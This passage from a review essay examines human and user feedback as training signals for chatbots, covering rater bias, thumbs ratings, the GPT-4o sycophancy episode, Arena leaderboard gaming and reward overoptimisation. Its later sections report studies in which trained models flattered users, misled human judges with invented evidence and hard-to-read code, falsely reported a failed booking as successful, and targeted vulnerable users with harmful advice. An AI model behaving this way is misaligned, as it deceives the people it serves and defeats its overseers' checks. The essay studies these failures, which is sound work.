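The paper also reports that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all of them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one recognisable group. It could still exclude people with unusual views about harm, who may have little else in common.

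A more direct test is to split the prompts in half and check whether people who give higher average ratings than others on one half also do so on the other. If they do, they are consistently lenient, even if their individual ratings are erratic. Averaging several ratings from the same person would reduce the noise while preserving that person's opinion. The developer could also ask the excluded people to judge a sample of prompts again, slowly, and see whether their ratings move towards the majority's.

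Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that the choice of filter affects safety labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Raters under strain

A person may also judge differently because their condition has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or exposure to disturbing material could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Chatbots trained on these raters' labels might then comfort and validate users too much.

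Their argument rests on a calculation. If a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, choices that would otherwise split evenly between two answers split 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting one. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove this shift. A reward model that fits the labels exactly would score the comforting answer higher by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

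Training can enlarge that advantage. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the idealised theory, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise 3.3-fold.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and nobody has measured f or δ. The evidence they cite on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where journalists and researchers have documented repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. It is still unclear whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, and whether such conditions change their choices.

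The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to disturbing content, but testing it requires records that only the companies and their contractors have. Outsiders can test some of the others on finished chatbots, for example by checking whether the extra warmth appears mainly in replies to people in distress. That pattern would be weak evidence about the raters' state, because well-rested people may also think distress deserves a warmer reply.

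Repeated items would be a much better test. A company could show a rater the same preference pairs at random points in a shift, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember them, and compare early choices with late ones. Because the pairs are the same, a change in the mix of tasks could not explain any difference. If tiredness only makes raters careless, their choices should become more random, but if the strain hypothesis is right, they should shift towards the comforting answer, even on pairs where they had earlier preferred the other one.

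## Feedback from users of deployed AI systems

A company that runs a chatbot collects far more user reactions to answers than any study with paid raters. These reactions come from people who asked the questions and know what they needed. However, the company seldom has a reference judgment to compare the reactions with, because no expert reads most of the answers.

### What companies record

The most familiar signals are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask the user to choose. Companies can record other signals without asking the user, such as whether they repeat a request, edit a draft before using it or come back the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users.

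Repeated requests, unedited use and daily visits are all ambiguous signals of quality. People may repeat a request because the answer was bad or because they want a second idea. Someone who sends a letter the chatbot drafted without editing it may have found it perfect or may not have read it. Someone who returns every day may find the chatbot useful or may have come to depend on it.

The way a company turns behaviour into a score can also mislead. Since June 2026, the public testing site Arena has ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. One score originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. Suppose one agent makes two mistakes in 100 turns and fixes one, while another makes 40 and fixes 30. The first would score 50% and the second 75%, although the second made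 20 times as many mistakes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site changed the score in September 2026 to cover every turn it can judge, so agents now get credit for not needing correction.

### Who presses the button

Anthropic warns that the people who rate answers from its chatbot, Claude, may not be typical users. They are also more likely to rate an answer when it is notably good or bad.

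This selection can change the share of positive ratings even when satisfaction stays the same. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 3% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Then 75% of the ratings are positive. If a warmer tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to press the button without satisfying anyone new, the positive share rises to 86%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

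On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

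OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

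OpenAI's standard tests of the combined update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

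OpenAI knows these facts first-hand but is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed or conclude that the thumbs-up button made ChatGPT sycophantic.

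OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both the training reward and the user test. If users tend to reward flattery, the test had the same bias it needed to detect, which would explain why it gave no warning. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but we can't judge from one case how reliable such impressions are, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

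OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In the first account, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure this.

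### Ratings before and after the consequences

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, call the user's partner "toxic", or write a message for the user to send to an ex. An AI model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its classifications against human labels. In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases occurred at rates of about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

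To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for these conversations with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation might distort | Ratings where the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings where later messages suggested it had happened |
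|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some people who had sent messages Claude drafted came back and wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it.

The lower ratings in the last column are partly a result of the method. The AI model often recognised a distorted action because the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to press thumbs-down. The model would be more likely to miss people who acted on the advice and were content, or who regretted it but never told Claude. The figures therefore don't measure how often satisfied users later change their minds. The result for beliefs is more informative, because someone who has accepted a false claim has no reason to complain about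 it, so a good rating is poor evidence that the claim was true.

The study also does not show that users would have preferred these answers to more careful ones, since each person rated only the conversation they had. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering ones, and the reward model picked the best answer to each prompt. Its picks were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers in general, so it neither strongly favoured such answers nor reliably avoided them.

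### Public votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets anyone type a question and compare answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and then learns which models wrote the answers. The site's operators use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the operators' paper on the site, Berkeley graduate students served as experts and again judged a random sample of 160 comparisons, all between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

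| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

The paper describes the agreement between voters and experts as high, but most of it could be due to chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won so often. If a voter and the first expert had picked GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 at their usual rates without reading the answers, they would have agreed on 75% of comparisons (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), compared with the 73% on which they did agree. The same calculation for all four pairings of voters and experts gives kappas between about −0.1 and 0.4. This calculation ignores ties, and including them would lower the agreement expected by chance.

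The check is therefore weak evidence that individual votes are sound. It is stronger evidence for the ranking, because voters and experts favoured the same model in both match-ups. But GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead of both opponents, and today's leading models are much closer together.

Critics have since questioned the votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that careless or malicious votes can corrupt the rankings even if they make up only 10% of the total. Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge sells human labels and benefits from doubts about free ones, so its figure needs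 independent confirmation.

Voters may also share a taste for long or elaborately formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for this. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the probability that a voter prefers A becomes

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A) − b × d))

where d is how much longer A's answer is and b is how strongly voters favour length, estimated from the votes. If A and B are equally good but A's extra length is worth 0.4, A wins about 60% of the votes. Without the correction, A would get a higher score than B, but with it the two scores are equal.

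The correction changed the rankings, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. A longer answer may win because it covers more of what the user asked. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with a later version that also corrects for sentiment, since a positive tone may accompany better answers.

In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, much as searchers favour results at the top of a page. They also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases with extra terms in the formula.

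### Companies that tune for the votes

A high rank on Arena is valuable publicity, so companies have reason to fit their models to its voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models and did not have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

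A company that chooses the best of many versions gains partly through luck. If it tests 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, each score has a standard error of about 6 points on Arena's scale, and the luckiest version will score about 14 points too high. In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

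New votes don't remove the rest of the gain, which comes from finding the version that voters really like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. That is true only if Arena's voters, who, according to the 2024 paper, were expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, want the same things as other users. After Llama 4's release, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025).

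Companies can also train on Arena's data, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in an experiment, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result does not show how many human votes a company would gain. The objection is fair, but the experiment suggests that training on Arena's questions helps with similar ones.

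Arena has since adopted some of the proposed changes. When a company has tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can still test several private versions and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score. In July 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

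### Rising standards

Long-running field data can also show whether the judges have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers alone do not explain the change. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

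Chen and colleagues conclude that users expected more as better models appeared. Users may instead have asked harder questions. The researchers allowed for language, subject and several measures of difficulty, but they could not fully rule this out because they had no access to the questions.

Under either explanation, a falling approval rate doesn't prove that a chatbot has got worse. A company can check by keeping a few old, unchanged models in its comparisons. If "both are bad" votes rise by five points for the current chatbot and four for the old models, only about one point is due to the chatbot. When Chen and colleagues made this adjustment using other unchanged models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

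### Estimating attentiveness without correct answers

Companies can test paid workers with questions whose answers they know, but users choose their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. Careful readers should choose the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model in a share m of comparisons, someone with attentiveness a, from 0 to 1, will choose it with probability

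1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Suppose m is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%. Their estimated attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. The 95% confidence interval covers everything from 0 to 1, so 50 comparisons are too few to tell how attentive one user is. Cai and Li therefore first estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, using a two-step iterative method like Dawid and Skene's, and then combine that estimate with each user's own choices.

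The company can't estimate m from the choices alone. If m were 0.6, fully attentive users would choose the stronger model 60% of the time, and so would users with an attentiveness of 0.2 if m were 1. Cai and Li propose having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate m. An error in m makes all users look more or less attentive but doesn't change their order, so the error matters little if the company only drops the lowest-ranked users.

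The researchers tested the method by simulating 400 users who each made 50 choices, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They removed the fifth of users who seemed least attentive and trained a small language model on the remaining choices. The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version.

| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | Trained on all users | Least attentive fifth removed | Filtered by true attentiveness |
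|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was clearly stronger, even though it left less training data. It made no difference when the models were equally good, because both careful and careless users then choose each model equally often.

No real users took part, and real users ask about different topics. In an AI-judged comparison in the Chatbot Arena paper, GPT-4 beat a Llama 2 model on 97% of prompts about programming games but only 53% of prompts about film recommendations. An attentive user who asked only about films would therefore appear to click almost at random. Cai and Li suggest addressing this by grouping users by topic. As with Dawid and Skene's method, people who always pick the longer answer can pass for careful judges, in this case if the stronger model writes longer answers.

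### Judging a sample with care

Field data covers needs that test designers didn't think of, and it can expose a problem quickly. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within two days of the full release, after its own tests had missed it. But field data can't show whether a satisfied user was well served. For example, a parent who asks about a lung infection may give a thumbs-up to a clear, kind answer that contains the wrong dose.

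To find out, a company could have experts judge a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody rated. Suppose 1% of conversations get a thumbs-up, 0.2% get a thumbs-down and the rest get neither. Experts check 200 from each group and find that the chatbot served the user well in 80% of the first, 30% of the second and 70% of the unrated ones. The overall share is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.002 × 0.3 + 0.988 × 0.7

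or 70%, although 83% of the ratings were positive. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the unrated conversations, so a company that wants to know how well it serves its users should spend most of the experts' time on those. If it wants to know whether thumbs are good enough for training, it needs more of the rated ones.

Experts can't judge an AI system's advice about whether to message an ex the way they can check a drug dose. For advice like this, the company that deployed the system could ask a random sample of users a few weeks later whether they followed it and how things turned out. Some would not reply, but the company would know how many and could check whether their conversations differed from those of users who did.

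Privacy makes representative samples of conversations difficult to collect. When someone rates a conversation with Claude, Anthropic receives the full text, but it keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Rated conversations are therefore easier to check carefully, although they are less representative than ordinary ones.

Outside researchers have even less access. According to Anthropic, they must rely on companies' published analyses or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. The company has let three outside institutions study Claude conversations through a tool that reports general patterns without showing them individual conversations. This protects users' privacy, but an expert checking a dose in an answer has to read that answer, so users would first have to agree to share it.

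## Training on the cheap signal and testing against the expensive one

Suppose experts check a sample of a chatbot's conversations and find that answers with a thumbs-up are usually better than the rest. The company then trains the chatbot to get more thumbs-ups. The experts saw only answers from before this training, when being clear and correct may have been the surest way to get one. But training reinforces anything that gets a thumbs-up, including flattery, so ratings can rise while the answers get worse, even though the original check was sound.

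### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, called a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. This is stricter than some earlier definitions, which relied mainly on correlation between the two. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and patients with the same surrogate readings must fare equally well whichever treatment they received. A surrogate therefore qualifies only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for those that lower cholesterol.

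A hypothetical trial shows what can go wrong. Doctors give 1,000 heart patients a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats and give another 1,000 no drug.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with irregular heartbeats | 500 | 200 |
| Deaths among these patients | 50 (10%) | 28 (14%) |
| Deaths among the other patients | 20 (4%) | 64 (8%) |
| All deaths | 70 | 92 |

Irregular heartbeats predict death in both groups, and the drug makes them much rarer. But deaths rise from 70 to 92, because the drug also adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of dying in some other way. The reduction in irregular heartbeats alone would have lowered deaths to 52. Prentice's condition fails because, among patients with the same heartbeat status, those who took the drug die more often.

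Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate measure but worsens the outcome that the measure was meant to predict. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that was approved because it reduced a dangerous kind of irregular heartbeat. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. The paradox has three possible causes: the treatment has a harmful side effect, a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others.

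For a chatbot, the treatment is training, the surrogate is the proxy's score and the outcome is the reference judgment. A developer can then check Prentice's condition by having experts compare answers from before and after training that have the same proxy score. If the experts rate the newer answers lower, the chatbot has learned to raise its score in ways that don't improve the answers.

Passing this check isn't conclusive. Even in a randomised trial, patients with the same surrogate reading can still differ in other respects, because the reading is taken after treatment. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues favour evidence from many trials, which shows whether treatments that improve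 the surrogate more also help patients more. Similarly, a developer could do several training runs with different data or settings and check whether experts like the results best from the runs with the largest gains on the proxy.

### How much of a gain is real

AI researchers usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much damage it does to use a measure as a target depends on the kind of error in the measure.

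Suppose the proxy's score for an answer is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and both have a variance of 1. Proxy and quality then correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Among answers with a given score, the expected quality above average is

score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

so exactly half of any gain in score is real. If a developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will score about 3.5 points above average and be about 1.8 points better. Choosing from 1,000 answers raises these figures to about 4.6 and 2.3. The proxy exaggerates the progress, but the progress continues.

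In the next example, the error has a heavy tail, so very large errors are rare but not astronomically rare. The chance of an error bigger than x, in either direction, is 0.19/x³ for x above 0.58. The variance is still 1 and the correlation is still 0.71.

| Proxy score above average | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
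| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 4, the real gain is much the same with or without heavy-tailed error. At higher scores, the real gain almost vanishes if the error is heavy-tailed, because an ordinary answer with a huge error is far more common than an extraordinarily good answer. A developer could not tell which case applied from a validation study that reported only the correlation.

Mathematical work supports both halves of this picture. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting ever harder on the proxy raises expected quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect with normal error, but shows that with power-law error, the kind in the table, proxy and goal can become negatively correlated. *The Strong, Weak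 and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality and constructs a case in which maximising the proxy minimises the goal. Errors in human judgment are seldom independent of the answer. For example, a reader who likes confident prose makes the largest errors on answers that are confident and wrong.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a reward model before the real gains stop. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as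 proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the chatbot itself. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the original chatbot's, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

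best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it diminishes. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers to choose from. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape.

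They attribute α partly to the ordinary noise of the previous example, and β mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

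Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

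√(the smaller of log M and K)

The formula fitted their results closely. It implies that a developer should let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. More data also brings diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%.

In all three studies, an AI model made the final judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. If the gold judge wrongly rates an answer highly, that answer still counts as a success.

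### People as the final judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with RLHF and had people judge their outputs before and after training, on two tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

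The story task had two versions, each with a different reward model. One was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated arguments about such stories without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests of their own. This proxy looked well validated because its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

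The judges were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes per story question and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the story and run the programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each setting.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
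|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for the story task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained story models gave more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong choices. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less, so the training method itself did not cause these failures.

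Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that the reward models never saw the story. The models being trained saw only about the first tenth of it, which left out the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Without that information, a model can learn to sound convincing but can't learn to answer correctly.

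Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Arena votes. They used a newer model that could take in the whole story, also gave the story to the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had enough computing time for only this setting and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut off at the end, which is less severe than the cuts to the stories but could have encouraged dense code.

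The criticism is convincing about the size of the effect on the story task, and a developer should not expect standard RLHF to mislead people this much. The programming result is more reliable because most of those problems were complete. The story experiment is still informative about proxies, because a reward model without the story resembles a crowd worker who judges a medical answer in 30 seconds without looking anything up. Neither has the information needed to reward accuracy, so training on their ratings can only reward answers for looking accurate.

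### Training on users' ratings

Ratings from users leave even more room for this, since a chatbot may know something about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions.

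The original model behaved well in nearly all these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence when users hoped it would. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error the user could not see, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In a second experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and misled them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Averages would hide this, since experts who checked 200 random conversations would expect to see only about four with such users. The model also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

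Two countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

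All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training can do with such ratings but don't measure how common those ratings are. OpenAI's GPT-4o update the following year suggests that the concern is realistic, although thumbs ratings were only one of several changes it made.

### When noisy labels do little harm

Suppose a labeller who would otherwise choose correctly presses the wrong button at random 30% of the time. The average of the labels is then only 40% as far from an even split as it would be without these errors. When the two answers are close, the developer needs about 1/0.4², or six, noisy labels to learn as much as from one perfect label. The noisy labels are therefore better value if each costs a tenth as much. Aouad and colleagues likewise found, in theory and experiment, that random label noise lowers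 the gain but does not change the form of their law.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that even agreement between labels can matter less than one might expect. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 preference pairs per task in ten rounds. In some runs, 50 crowd workers compared each pair of clips of the figure's movements, and the majority choice became the label. In others, the label came from a formula that defined the task. The table shows performance relative to a figure trained directly on the formula, which scores 1.

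| Task | Up to the last round of labels: crowd | Up to the last round of labels: formula | Afterwards: crowd | Afterwards: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Until the last round, the two kinds of label worked about equally well on every task, although how closely they matched varied by task and round. In the first round, the crowd's labels gave better results. Training only on pairs where the workers strongly agreed with one another brought no meaningful improvement.

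These results are evidence against requiring a high agreement score before trying a cheap signal. But the formula's advantage at the end of training matters more to developers of advanced chatbots. Early in training the clips differed greatly, and a roughly correct label was enough. Later they looked alike, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer tell which was closer to the goal. The largest gap at the end was on standing, the task where the crowd's labels had matched the formula's least, so agreement still mattered to some extent. Taking the majority vote of 50 people also removes most individual carelessness, so the experiment is weak evidence about single labels from hurried workers.

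### When shared bias does much harm

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* that a bias labellers share behaves quite differently from random mistakes. They took pairs of AI answers and signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the answers. When two answers were equally good, the annotators picked the one with a favoured kind of name roughly 70% of the time. Direct preference optimisation amplified this bias, turning a model that used both kinds of name equally often into one that used the favoured kind 96% of the time.

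Their remedy, bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation, gives each annotator a number θ for how strongly they favour a particular attribute. If g is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it, the probability that the annotator prefers A becomes

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A) − θ × (g(A) − g(B))))

This resembles Arena's correction for style, but it is applied during training. The model learns less from an annotator's choice when the chosen answer has the attribute they favour, and more when they choose against their bias.

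The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases. On MultiPref, whose labels come from real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training produced. The judged quality of the answers did not fall in either case. But the developer has to name the attribute in advance, and when the researchers named only one of the two planted biases, the other remained.

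Ferrara and colleagues also prove that no amount of labelling is enough to determine how large the annotators' average bias is, only how their biases differ. If everyone favours long answers by the same amount, the labels look the same as they would if length really made answers that much better. By default, the method treats the whole shared preference as bias and keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the original model. This is clearly right for the names, but for length it may discard some real value, as Arena's correction can.

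### What a training test adds, and what it costs

Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments give the clearest reason not to rely on label agreement. The gold judge supplied the training labels, so a validation study would have found perfect agreement. Training against the resulting reward models still led to overoptimisation, because the models scored some unlabelled answers wrongly, and comparing labels can't reveal those errors.

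To test a cheap signal through training, the developer trains one model on the cheap labels and another, from the same starting point, on expensive ones. The expensive judges then compare the models' answers without knowing which model produced each. Scores from several stages of training show whether quality is still rising or has started to fall. The test can also support using a cheap signal, as it largely did for the saliency model trained on mouse data.

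The result applies only to the model, training method and amount of training that the developer tested, much as a surrogate endpoint applies only to particular drugs. It also depends on how accurate the final judges are. In Wen and colleagues' study, people approved most of the wrong answers from models trained to answer questions about stories, so without the answer key the training would have looked like a success.

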